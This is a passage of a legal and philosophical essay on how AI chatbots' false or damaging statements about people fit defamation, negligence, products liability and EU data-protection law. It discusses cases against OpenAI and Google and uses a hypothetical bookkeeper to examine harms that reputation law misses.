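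A general warning also gives even a careful reader little reason to reject a particular answer. In Oumi's test, Google's overviews were right 91% of the time in February 2026. A reader who heeded the warning and knew that figure should still think any one answer was 91% likely to be right. The true figure may be far lower for claims about obscure people, but the warning doesn't indicate this, since its wording is the same beside the invented conviction in answer A and the real court order in answer F. Even the word "allegedly", which attaches to a single claim, barely changed people's judgements in the experiment by Baum and colleagues. A standing notice at the edge of the screen probably changes them less, though that experiment did not test one.

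Disclaimers may become even less effective as chatbots improve. The lawyer Nataly Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the more people trust AI, the harder it will be to maintain that a reasonable user would not take its output as fact. A more accurate chatbot makes fewer false statements, but if Tedone is right, each one is more likely to count as defamation.

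### Proving that somebody received the answer

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Several accused him of serious crimes. He says the statements were all invented. Google does not contend that they are true, but argued that he had not shown who received them.

Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had seen the statements, and that two people he did not name had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also relied on an output from the AI itself for the claim that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

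Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI unreliable while relying on it for the figure of 2.8 million people. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams rejected this objection for now, because accepting it would mean assuming that the AI never output anything true. At this stage she had to draw every reasonable inference in Starbuck's favour. She thought it at least possible that the AI tracked its users, had counted them correctly and had not been manipulated into giving the figure. She then inferred that some of the 2.8 million had received some of the 22 statements.

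Outside a motion to dismiss, the user count is very poor evidence. A language model has no record of other people's conversations unless the developer connects it to one, and nothing in the opinion shows that Google did. Without such a record, a count of users is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied. A model can easily generate an exact seven-digit figure, even though such precision suggests that somebody counted.

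The Delaware ruling decides very little about what happened, because Delaware judges ask only whether a plaintiff's success is possible, a lower bar than the "plausibility" that federal courts require. The summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with the law professor Eugene Volokh, calls the state's rules unusually permissive. The judge did not find that the statements were false, that 2.8 million people saw them, that Google is liable or that AI output can be defamatory. Google had assumed the last point for the purposes of the motion, and the judge wrote that she was taking no position on whether Starbuck's claim was viable. A court in Munich went further and held Google responsible for its AI's answers, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*, but the plaintiffs there were companies.

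Adams noted in the Delaware opinion that state law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory. This rule could matter at every stage. Riehl's disbelief helped end the Georgia case, but it would not have been decisive in Delaware. An employer who read answer A and was unsure whether to believe it would still count as a recipient there.

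Marta Lind needs only one recipient, but she has difficulty finding out about that person. Courts can presume that somebody read an article printed in a newspaper, but a chatbot's answer has no print run from which to presume a reader. Chatbot answers also vary, so typing in the employer's question would show her only what the chatbot can output, not what the employer read. Riehl and Walters tried to reproduce the embezzlement claim, and OpenAI told the court there was no evidence that ChatGPT had ever repeated it.

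Companies may hold better evidence. In the Georgia case, OpenAI filed a message-by-message log of Riehl's conversations. A similar log could establish what the employer saw, but it would belong to the employer's account, and Marta Lind would probably need a lawsuit to get it. Before she could sue, she would already have to know that there was something to find. A screenshot from somebody in the employer's office would help her more than any chatbot output about who had seen its statements.

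In England, the same variation between answers makes serious harm harder to prove. Tedone expects a claimant to struggle if the only person who read the statement did not believe it. But the judge's remarks in *Dhir v Saddler* suggest that one reader could be enough if that reader believed the statement and was about to hire the claimant. Tedone also thinks it is unsettled who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

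### Harm when only one person read it

Walters admitted that ChatGPT's answer had not harmed him, which was another of the three reasons he lost. He had also never asked OpenAI for a retraction, so Georgia law barred him from claiming punitive damages. Starbuck has alleged that he fears for his own safety and his family's. Adams accepted this as a sufficient allegation of harm for now, even under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume that a defamatory statement caused damage.

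Marta Lind could more easily show harm if she lost the job and could prove that the chatbot's answer was the reason. Delaware's rule on belief would not help her prove that. A court might agree that the answer was published even if no one believed it, but an employer who didn't believe it presumably turned her down for some other reason.

If Marta Lind could not prove why she lost the job, she would want a jury to presume harm, but the Georgia ruling could make that harder. The court treated ChatGPT's answer as a matter of public concern because it described a publicly filed lawsuit, and for such matters a plaintiff must prove actual malice to get presumed damages. Answer A also describes a court case, although an invented one. Under a broad reading of the ruling, a false accusation would get more protection when presented as court news than when presented as gossip. *Dun & Bradstreet* is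 a reason to reject that reading, because the Supreme Court treated a false report of a bankruptcy, which is also a court matter, as a private concern. That report went to five subscribers, and the answer about Lind went to one employer.

### What a company knows about an answer

A public figure must also prove actual malice. If the defendant is an organisation, the public figure must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, those people are usually a reporter and an editor who read the article before it appeared, but nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does.

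This makes actual malice very hard to prove for an error that nobody has reported. In the Georgia case, there was no evidence that any employee knew about the answer before Riehl saw it. The court pointed to OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations and warn users, which the company's expert called "industry-leading". Walters offered no expert. Goldman reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination does not act with actual malice.

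A complaint from the subject could change that. Starbuck had been complaining publicly since December 2023, when an earlier Google chatbot generated false claims about him. A Google employee had also corresponded with him by email. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in the lawsuit date from after the second letter. The court has not seen the letters, so it doesn't know which claims they listed. Adams held it possible that they listed the same claims as the lawsuit and reached the people who could have acted.

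She also let Starbuck rely on another output from the AI, according to which Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. This output is weak evidence for the same reason as the figure of 2.8 million. A model can't reliably explain why its developers made their choices, and the wording of a question can cause it to generate an admission. The letters are much better evidence, because people wrote them, Google received them and both sides can produce copies.

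According to Reason, Keene alleges that he complained to Google on 27 May 2025, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. He filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he now alleges further false statements up to late September 2026. One, from June 2026, repeated a 2025 overview's claim that he was serving a life sentence in a particular prison. Others were new, such as the claim that he had dealt in guns.

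Bot Mutiny reports that Keene must prove actual malice because he counts as a limited public figure. If Google had apologised for the claim about a life sentence and then displayed it again a year later, he could argue that the company knew that statement was false. Google would not have known from the apology that its model would make new claims, such as calling him a gun dealer. For those, he would have to argue that Google was reckless in continuing to generate summaries about him at all. These are allegations, and Google had not responded to the new complaint by the middle of October.

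A private individual would not need to prove what Google knew, but a complaint would help her too. Once she has told a company which claim about her is false, it can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen the error. But Marta Lind can't complain about an answer she has never seen. Even if she finds out after losing the job, her complaint can only help prevent the chatbot from repeating the claim to the next employer.

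### What negligence would mean for a private individual

None of the three rulings settles what a private plaintiff would have to prove about the care a chatbot developer took. The Georgia court came closest, because it also considered negligence in case Walters was not a public figure, and found that he had not shown that either.

The court gave two reasons, both of which Goldman quotes. First, Walters had produced no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. Second, the court rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would sometimes invent things. It said this would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care, because anyone operating a language model would then be liable for its every mistake.

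The second reason is sound, but it only rules out the broadest version of the argument. A plaintiff would not be asking for strict liability if they could name a specific precaution and show that it worked and that a careful developer would have taken it. The first reason concerns a gap in this plaintiff's evidence, which would be expensive to fill because it takes experts to establish what the industry does and what it should do. Goldman adds that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by itself, so it will nearly always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not.

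OpenAI's expert said that no useful precaution of this kind exists. In the passages that OpenAI quotes, he said that it is "not technically feasible" for a developer to monitor the factual accuracy of output, and that any attempt to intervene in real time would undermine the purpose of a system that writes new text in seconds. He gave this opinion in November 2024, and the chatbot Riehl used could not search the web.

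The argument is weaker for a product that cites its sources, because the developer can at least check whether a cited page contains the claim. Xu and colleagues had a language model check the claims in AI Overviews against the cited pages, and human checkers almost always agreed with it. They did this for research, after the answers had been generated. Checking every answer before showing it would cost money and make users wait. If Keene is right that the Wikipedia article did not mention a life sentence, this kind of check could have caught the error.

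A private plaintiff's case would then depend on which precaution would have prevented the error. Comparing the answer with its sources should stop answer A, since no page reports the conviction, which never happened. It would not stop answer E, because the page about the namesake is real. To prevent that error, the system would need to match a second detail, such as an employer, town or age, before connecting a criminal record to a person. Answer D would pass both checks, because the posts exist and are about the right woman. A developer could avoid it only by not repeating anonymous accusations about private people, and it is harder to call a company careless for choosing to include them than for failing to check an answer.

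These precautions also block true statements. Suppose that 1,000 answers report a named person's criminal conviction and that 100 of them are wrong. A rule requiring a second matching detail stops 90 of the wrong answers, but also 180 of the 900 right ones, because many court reports contain little more than a name. The error rate in the remaining answers falls from 10% to just over 1%, but the rule blocks two true answers for each false one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. Some of the blocked true answers will contain information that an employer choosing a bookkeeper ought to know, like the court order in answer F.

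A jury would have to decide whether a careful developer would accept that exchange. Under the New Jersey instructions, jurors consider how much damage a statement would do if it were false, and by that measure criminal accusations against named people are the best candidates for extra checks. A developer could reasonably reply that two juries might disagree about the same rule, so it could not know in advance how much care is enough.

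### Blocking reported claims or redesigning the product

Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023), published before any court had ruled on a chatbot defamation claim, proposes two approaches. In the first, often called notice-and-block, someone who learns that a chatbot is generating a specific false accusation about her tells the company, which then has to filter that accusation out of later answers. If the company does nothing, it continues to publish something it has been told is false, and even a public figure might then be able to prove actual malice. The second approach is for private figures, who could argue that the company designed the product carelessly, for example by letting it display quotations without checking whether anyone had written or said them.

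Notice-and-block takes less work, because the company has to act only on the claims that people report. It also avoids most of the argument about industry standards. But because it relies on complaints, it can't stop the first reader from seeing the claim. Better design would protect someone like Marta Lind even if she knew nothing about it, though some users would get slower or less complete answers.

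Blocking can also be crude in practice. A model can word one accusation in many ways, so a filter that looks for particular words will miss some of them, and the simplest alternative is to block the name. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped in the middle of an answer whenever it reached certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison. The block also stopped answers about everyone else called Brian Hood. If OpenAI blocked "Marta Lind", the filter would remove the invented conviction, but also the real court order and answers about every other woman of that name.

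The company also can't easily tell whether a complaint is true. It risks a lawsuit if it leaves a false claim in place but very little if it removes a true one, so it has good reason to block claims without investigating. People with something real to hide would soon notice this and complain about true claims to get them removed. Asking for some evidence with each complaint would help, but a person can't easily document that she was never convicted of anything.

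Some lawyers would prefer to treat a damaging answer as a product defect, as Nina Brown, a professor of communications law, proposed in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023). In a products liability case, the court asks whether a design was unreasonably dangerous and, in many states, whether a safer one was available. This suits chatbots in one respect, because the court examines the engineering and nobody needs to have had a state of mind about Marta Lind. The approach also overlaps heavily with Volokh's argument about negligent design, because the same checks could serve as the safer alternative in either kind of case.

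A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 shows where the two approaches differ. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* alleges that her former boyfriend, who was suffering from delusions, used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports describing her as psychologically defective and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She says she reported this to OpenAI in November 2025, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but then did nothing. Her claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

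In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), Volokh doubts that most of the claims will succeed. He explains that products liability generally requires physical injury to a person or to property, and the plaintiff's injuries, though serious, appear to be emotional. The First Amendment is another obstacle. American courts have repeatedly refused to let people sue for negligence over the content of films, games and songs, partly because they consider a test that weighs risks against benefits too vague for speakers to know what they may say.

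He also worries about how much she asks the court to forbid. Her requests include an order that would stop ChatGPT from generating psychological analyses of identifiable people. The order would cover the reports about her, but it might also stop someone from describing a brother's symptoms and asking what could be wrong.

Defamation avoids both obstacles. It allows damages for emotional distress without physical injury, and under *Gertz* a private plaintiff may win by proving negligence, even though the case concerns speech. Her complaint, as filed, did not include a defamation claim, but Volokh thinks one might be viable. ChatGPT's statements to the boyfriend could count as publication even if he was the only reader, and OpenAI might also be liable for his forwarding them if it should have foreseen that he would. Much would depend on the exact wording, since a vague judgement of someone's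 character is no easier to disprove when it is presented in a clinical format.

For false statements of fact, negligent defamation seems a better claim than products liability. Products liability would add most where a plaintiff can't point to a false statement, but the objections to it are also most serious in those cases, unless she has suffered a physical injury.

### Lawsuits by private people so far

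The plaintiff in *Doe* appears to be a private individual. The Volokh Conspiracy described her case in mid-April 2026, a few days after she filed it, when no court had ruled on her claims.

The other candidate is Jeffery Battle, a technologist, whose case closely resembles answer E. He sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023 because Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist whose first name is spelled slightly differently. No court decided whether the technologist was a private figure or whether Microsoft had been careless. The judge granted Microsoft's request to send the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts. When Haynes Boone reviewed the case, the public record did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

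Arbitrators' decisions are usually confidential and do not bind later courts, so a victory for Battle might not help the next person a chatbot confuses with a criminal. Marta Lind might be able to stay in court, because arbitration normally requires an agreement, and if she has never used the chatbot, she has probably never accepted its terms.

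## Harms to reputation that a defamation claim does not reach

Walters, Starbuck, Keene and Battle could sue because each found out what a chatbot had generated about them and could point to a false statement of fact. Many of the answers an employer might get about Marta Lind would either never come to her attention or contain no false statement of fact. This is the basis for the argument that defamation law leaves a gap.

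1. A person can lose standing through claims that are true, claims that only insinuate, and claims she never finds out about.
2. Defamation law gives her no practical remedy for any of these.
3. Among people, social brakes such as small audiences and the risk to the speaker's own name partly restrain such claims.
4. Chatbots weaken those brakes.
5. Therefore neither defamation law nor social brakes restrain some of the harm that chatbots do to people's standing.

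Premise 2 covers two different obstacles. True claims and vague insinuations fall outside the definition of defamation, so a plaintiff would lose even if she knew exactly what the chatbot had said. An undiscovered false accusation meets every element of the definition, and the only obstacle is that the person accused doesn't know to sue. Telling that person what the chatbot said might be enough, whereas changing the definition would not help.

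Premises 3 and 4 are matters of degree, and a weakened check on a damaging claim may still have some effect. They therefore support only the conclusion that such a claim meets less resistance when it comes from a chatbot than from a neighbour. The argument also doesn't show that every loss of standing is unjust.

### What a person loses when she loses her reputation

In a 1986 article, Robert Post, now one of the drafters of the next Restatement, found that the common law treats reputation as property, as honour and as dignity. He argued that defamation law is muddled because judges never settled on one of these ideas. Arbel (2024), in *A Social Status Theory of Defamation Law*, calls Post's work the best attempt so far to work out what defamation law is for.

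If reputation is property, a person earns it through talent and work and can use it to get a job or credit, so damage to it is a loss of money. This account covers a lost job but few other harms. Suppose an employer reads that colleagues find Marta Lind evasive, hires her anyway and never quite trusts her. She still has her salary, so on the property account she has lost almost nothing.

Honour is the respect that goes with a position in society. Historically, people inherited it, and an old English law protected only the "great men of the realm". *Searching for a Theoretical Basis of Defamation Law*, a chapter of *Defamation in the Digital Age*, dismisses this account as outdated. That is fair for noblemen, but some jobs still carry a kind of honour. Teachers trust Lind's figures because she is the bookkeeper. If the head teacher reads answer C and quietly asks someone else to recount the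 cash, Lind has lost some of the respect that came with her job.

Dignity is the respect that everyone deserves as a member of a community, whatever they have achieved. On this account, exclusion and humiliation are harms even when they cause no financial loss, and a court that rules for a plaintiff also confirms that she belongs. Arbel objects that some of the worst indignities happen in private, such as a racist remark in a job interview, and that defamation law does not cover them because no third person heard. German law goes further in protecting dignity. Oster (2020), in *Theories of reputation*, explains that the German criminal code punishes insults addressed only to the victim, and that German courts protect the reputations of the dead to some extent.

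Arbel would replace all three accounts with the idea that defamation law protects legitimately earned social status. This explains why someone other than its subject must hear the statement, since status exists only among other people. Ardia (2010) similarly argues in *Reputation in a Networked World* that reputation consists of other people's opinions. Marta Lind's reputation can therefore change without her knowledge.

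Ardia adds that reputation is partly a public good, because people use it to judge strangers they can't observe themselves. A false claim misleads everyone who relies on it, including the employer who turns down an honest bookkeeper. Heymann also argues that theories of reputation focus too much on the plaintiff.

The accounts differ on a case that chatbots could make common. Suppose the employer reads the invented conviction and thinks worse of Marta Lind, but had already decided to hire someone else. On the property account she has lost nothing, while on Arbel's account she has lost status with one person. American lawyers disagree in the same way about whether juries should be able to presume damage, and a paper excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that they won't settle the question until they are clearer about which injuries defamation law exists to redress.

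### Answers the subject never sees

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers about Marta Lind contain a false claim, and that the answers are independent. If she asks about herself 20 times, the probability that she sees no false claim is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If 200 other people each ask once, about four of them will see a false claim, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a clean result is weak evidence that the chatbot does not make the claim. She would need 149 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even a claim that appeared in 13% of answers would have a 6% chance of not appearing in any of the 20 checks.

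Two hundred is a lot of people to ask about a school bookkeeper. If only five ask, the chance that any of them sees the false claim is just under 10%, so she will probably be fine. But among a million people in her position, somebody would read a false claim about roughly 96,000 of them. If all million had asked the chatbot about themselves 20 times each, about 64,000 of those 96,000 would have seen no false claim.

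The calculation also assumes that she asks the same question as everyone else. The employer asks whether she is honest with money, while she may just type her name. If her wording brings up the claim in only 0.5% of answers, there is a 90% chance that all 20 of her checks will miss it. She would have to guess what a suspicious stranger might ask about her, and then ask it repeatedly.

Self-checking works much better when the claim has a stable source. If the chatbot repeats the forum allegation in 80% of its answers, two checks will miss it only 4% of the time. Answer D is fairly easy to find this way, but an occasional invention like answer A or mix-up with a namesake is not. A developer could run thousands of checks automatically but doesn't know which claims about her are true.

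Rumours among people can also stay hidden from their subject. But four parents who have heard the same story about the school's bookkeeper probably know one another, and one of them may know her well enough to tell her. Four strangers who asked a chatbot have no such connection, and they may not know that their answers differed.

### Quiet exclusion

Krueger and Osler worry about a "soft" blacklist, in which people pass someone over without telling her why. An employer doesn't have to believe the chatbot to do this. If two candidates are equally good and the chatbot has raised a doubt about one, the employer loses nothing by choosing the other. A landlord with several applicants for a flat is in the same position.

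Human gossip can also damage a reputation, but what people hear varies from place to place. If Marta Lind applies to ten schools and each phones a different former colleague, one hostile colleague hurts her chances at only one school. If all ten ask the same chatbot, and it has found the forum posts, all ten may read about the missing money. Moving to another town would help her escape the hostile colleague but not the posts.

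Evidence that this has happened to private people is scarce, as one would expect, since most of those affected don't know. The clearest documented case involves a public figure, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled his 19 December 2025 concert after an AI Overview falsely identified him as a convicted sex offender. It later apologised publicly for a decision "based on incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" (Stoddard, 2026, *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*).

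MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for 1.5 million Canadian dollars, split equally between general, aggravated and punitive damages. On 29 July his side filed a notice ending the lawsuit (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). The notice gives no reason, and neither he nor Google answered questions about it. No court tested any of his claims, so the case does not show whether Google was liable. The apology is better evidence than the lawsuit because it comes from the people who made the decision, and admitting it was embarrassing for them.

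A defamation claim could in principle have reached this harm, since the overview stated something false and checkable. The case is useful here because MacIsaac found out about the summary when the organisers confronted him with it. He also had a scheduled date and an audience that would notice his absence. Marta Lind would have none of these ways to find out, because she would get only a polite rejection email.

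### A company that could count its losses

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts. When asked, former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. Executives then found the claim at the top of Google's results, and the search box suggested it as soon as they typed the company's name, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). They tried Google's correction tools without success.

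The company sued in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025, as PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports, and the case then moved to federal court. Four of its officers are also plaintiffs because some of the overviews named them, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. Their position is closer to Marta Lind's than the company's is, though the overviews named them because of the business they run. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited reported a lawsuit by the attorney general. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, but the cancelled contracts are a kind of evidence most individuals will never have.

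A business makes enough sales that somebody will notice and ask why if cancellations rise from 10 customers in 100 to 25. But if Marta Lind normally gets one offer for every six jobs she applies for, six rejections look like bad luck. Customers who back out of a contract also have to tell the company something, while an employer doesn't have to give a rejected applicant a reason.

The property account of reputation fits Wolf River almost perfectly. Its founder told reporters about the work of "building up a good name", and the damage appears in the company's financial records. Oster points out that dignity can't explain why courts protect companies' reputations, since companies have no dignity. English law reflects this by requiring trading companies, but not individuals, to show serious financial loss. An individual may therefore have an easier legal test to meet but much more trouble gathering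 the evidence.

Large groups of individuals can sometimes do what a company does. A group of mostly Black and Hispanic renters sued SafeRent, whose software scored prospective tenants, for discriminating against minority applicants. *AI Gossip* notes that SafeRent settled and agreed to stop using the algorithm. The case is only a partial parallel because it concerned a score, not a statement about anyone's conduct. Sporadic false claims about unrelated individuals also lack the pattern across many people that a lawyer can look for in a discrimination case.

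### Wrong names after news events

After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, CBS News found that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had named the wrong person as the suspect in several posts before the authorities released the real suspect's name. Grok later posted a correction, but users were already circulating the wrong person's name and face.

In January 2026, after an immigration agent shot a woman in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok to remove the agent's mask from a picture. Grok couldn't recover the hidden face, so it generated a plausible one. The pictures spread with a name of unclear origin, and NPR reported that strangers targeted at least two men who had that name but no connection to the shooting. One ran a gun shop in another state.

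People in this position find out almost at once, so detection is not a problem, and the false accusation is specific enough for a defamation claim. But in the Minneapolis case, people added the name to a face the chatbot had supplied, which makes it hard to say whose statement hurt the man with the gun shop. A correction also comes too late to help much when the worst of the abuse happens within the first day.

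### Old truths and missing dates

A true statement can harm someone decades later. Krueger and Osler retell a case from Solove's *The Future of Reputation* (2007) about a man in his mid-thirties who had gone to prison briefly as a juvenile. He had a clean record afterwards, but he had once written about prison for specialised journals, and anyone who googled his name could find the articles. He lost jobs and relationships as a result.

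The case is nearly twenty years old and involves an ordinary search engine, so chatbots did not create this problem. Ardia described in 2010 how the internet removed the practical obstacles that used to keep personal information out of reach. Chatbots remove another of these obstacles. To learn about the man's past, someone had to find the articles among the search results and read them. A chatbot can fetch an obscure page, read it and put its most striking detail in the second sentence of an answer to a general question.

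Summaries also tend to omit dates. Marta Lind had treatment for alcohol dependence in her twenties and has been well since. An employer would react very differently to a summary that said only "She had treatment for alcohol dependence". Defamation law recognises that leaving something out can make a statement false, but Lind would struggle to argue this because every word of the summary is accurate and it contains no claim about the present.

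Any protection she has here must come from privacy law. In Canada, for example, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) announces an attempt to make Google comply with a finding that it broke the law by continuing to show certain articles in searches for one individual's name.

### Insinuation and small losses

Answer C insinuates by being vague, but a chatbot can also insinuate with precise and accurate sentences. Suppose an answer states that Marta Lind kept the school's books, that the school reported missing funds in 2024, and that she left the same year. Each claim could be true and linked to a source, and an automatic check against those sources would pass all three. The reader will still conclude that she took the money, even if the missing funds were in the canteen's account and she left to look after her mother.

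A court might help Marta Lind here. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Milkovich* covers facts that a statement implies, and evidence could disprove the implied claim that she stole from the school. But the developer would answer that the model only listed facts and that the employer drew the conclusion. With a human speaker, a court could look at whether he chose and arranged the facts to create that impression. A model may put the facts side by side only because they appeared in the same search results.

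Most of the harms she suffers from such answers will be small. *Searching for a Theoretical Basis of Defamation Law* draws on work that distinguishes strong ties, such as close friendships, from weak ones, such as business contacts and acquaintances. A terrible accusation can break strong ties, while a milder one breaks only weak ties and usually causes a financial loss. But somebody who loses enough weak ties can end up just as isolated.

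Suppose people look up Marta Lind 20 times over several years, when choosing a tenant, a treasurer for a sports club or a part-time bookkeeper, and each time a doubtful answer lowers her chances by five percentage points. On average, she loses one opportunity she would otherwise have had, but neither she nor a court could tell which one. She also couldn't see the answers, and all 20 may have been different, so there may be no single statement to complain about.

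The law also does poorly at adding up small losses across a population. *A Law and Norms Critique of the Constitutional Law of Defamation* argues that the Supreme Court seriously underestimated the costs of false, negative gossip when it relaxed the old rules, and that negligence was probably a better standard than recklessness for false statements. That criticism concerns how careful speakers must be, so it would not help with answers that are true or vague, for which the speaker is not liable regardless of fault.

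### What "technosocial harm" adds

Krueger and Osler call the damage that AI gossip does "technosocial harm". The term builds on their earlier idea of a technosocial niche, an environment with its own norms that technology and social life create together, such as a discussion forum, a family's group chat or an online game. What happens in a niche can also affect life offline. A forum can help someone come out to their family, and a group chat can lead to a street protest. Harm can likewise begin in an exchange on a screen and end with somebody losing access to a job, a group or a place.

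They list damaged reputation, blacklisting, shame and emotional distress as the main forms. The idea is useful because its focus on access describes what happens to Marta Lind when no single statement did the damage and no single person decided to exclude her. It also covers people who exclude themselves. Solove's ex-prisoner, for example, might stop applying for jobs because he expects every employer to look him up.

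The term "AI gossip" is less helpful for identifying the harms that defamation law misses. The three main examples given of AI gossip damaging a reputation are Brian Hood, Mark Walters and a law professor whom ChatGPT falsely associated with sexual harassment. All three involve definite, false statements of fact, which defamation law covers, and Walters conceded that the statement had done him no harm. Shame and distress also depend on the person knowing about the gossip, so they can't be part of what is wrong with an answer that the person never discovers.

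The term also has no threshold of severity, so losing a home and feeling awkward at a party could both qualify. That is acceptable in a philosophical description, but a judge or developer would need to know which harms are serious enough to act on.

### True claims that may wrong nobody

One could object that if a true claim lowers Marta Lind's standing, perhaps her standing was too high before. An employer who learns about the recent court order can make a better decision, and so can everyone else who has to trust someone with money. Reputation helps strangers cooperate only if it reflects bad news as well as good. A rule that suppressed damaging truths would help dishonest bookkeepers and hurt honest ones, because employers could no longer tell them apart.

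Post's view that a true statement takes away only undeserved esteem supports the objection. Arbel's account also supports it, since someone whose good reputation depends on a hidden court order did not earn that reputation legitimately.

The objection is right about answer F, and premise 1 must be revised, because not every loss of standing is a harm that anyone should restrain. But the objection is weaker against answer B. Marta Lind did not get her good name by deceiving anyone, since nobody owes an employer their medical history. Her case fits well with Fabre's view that accurate gossip can wrong its subject, and it resembles the case of the man with the juvenile record.

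It is hard to say when a true claim wrongs its subject. An employer might insist that any history of dependence matters in a job that involves handling cash, and some people would agree. The age of the fact, its relevance to the decision and whether the answer leaves out the recovery all seem to matter, but none of them provides a clear test. Still, the argument requires only that some true claims wrong their subject, and answer B is a good candidate.

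### How well the human brakes worked

Comparing chatbots with people may also understate the harm that human gossip does. The Dutch diary study found little scepticism among hearers, and people who gossip choose listeners who won't tell. Ardia describes defamation law as having grown up in small communities where everyone knew everyone. There, a story that reached only 50 people might have reached everyone whose opinion mattered, and a woman with a bad name had nowhere else to go.

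Marta Lind may be better off if the employer asks a chatbot instead of phoning a former colleague with a grudge, particularly if the chatbot declines to answer. The relevant comparison is between the chatbot and what the employer would have done otherwise. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for hiring.

The objection succeeds against most of the brakes on gossip. Hearers' scepticism was already weak, so chatbots can't have weakened it by much. The objection has less force against the limit on reach. Village gossip was cruel, but it mostly stayed in the village, and someone who moved 200 miles away could start again. That protection did not depend on anybody being fair or careful. Search engines had already damaged it, and a chatbot that reads every page about a person and offers the worst of them to any stranger damages it further. Premise 4 is much better supported as a claim about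 distance and time than as a claim about how critically people listen.

### Refusals, citations and logs

Chatbots also have safeguards that gossip lacks. Some refuse to discuss private people, and many cite their sources, which neighbours rarely do. Developers can keep exact records of what a chatbot said, so nobody needs to rely on memory. They can also correct a claim in one place, whereas stopping a rumour means tracking down everyone who heard it.

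Refusals and citations protect people only under certain conditions. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the refusals disappeared once the models could search the web. If newer chatbots behave the same way, they will stop refusing when they have the most information to reveal. Citations help only readers who open them, and the Pew data showed that few do. If Wolf River's complaint is accurate, customers cancelled even though they could have opened the links and found that no cited page mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general.

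Central correction could be the greatest advantage chatbots have over gossip, though it only helps when someone reports the claim. It also has the most disappointing record of those advantages. Wolf River's attempts at correction failed, and Keene alleges that Google displayed a claim again a year after apologising for it.

Before anyone sued, a developer could in principle search its logs for criminal accusations against named people and tell those people about them. But it would have to read its users' conversations and work out, for example, which Marta Lind an accusation was about. If it guessed wrong, it would send the accusation to a different Marta Lind.

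## Accuracy and privacy laws that do not require a damaged reputation

In the European Union, Marta Lind could object to a chatbot's answer without showing that anybody thinks less of her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable living person, whether it is damaging, flattering or trivial. It places duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the information. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and controllers to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Articles 15 to 17 let people ask for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, on certain grounds, have the data erased.

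The regulation covers automated processing and organised files, which leaves out most conversation, including a neighbour's gossip over coffee. Article 2 also exempts anything an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", which would normally include texting a friend about Marta Lind. The exemption does not cover publication to an unlimited audience. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish church volunteer whose web page mentioned a colleague's injured foot, because anyone on the internet could read the page.

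A company that runs a chatbot can't use the exemption, because it is not an individual and the chatbot is its business. Under the regulation's preamble, a company is still covered when it supplies the means for someone else's private activity. If a neighbour asks a chatbot about Marta Lind out of curiosity, only the neighbour is exempt. An employer who asks about her when hiring is not exempt.

The employer's duties could help her more than the chatbot company's. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source must generally tell that person within a month. She could also ask the employer for her recruitment file, including any chatbot answer it saved. If she made a request to the chatbot company, it could search its stored text for her name, but it couldn't list the answers its model might generate in future.

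### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a man convicted of murdering two of his children, though nobody has ever accused him of a crime. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and was close on the age gap between two of them.

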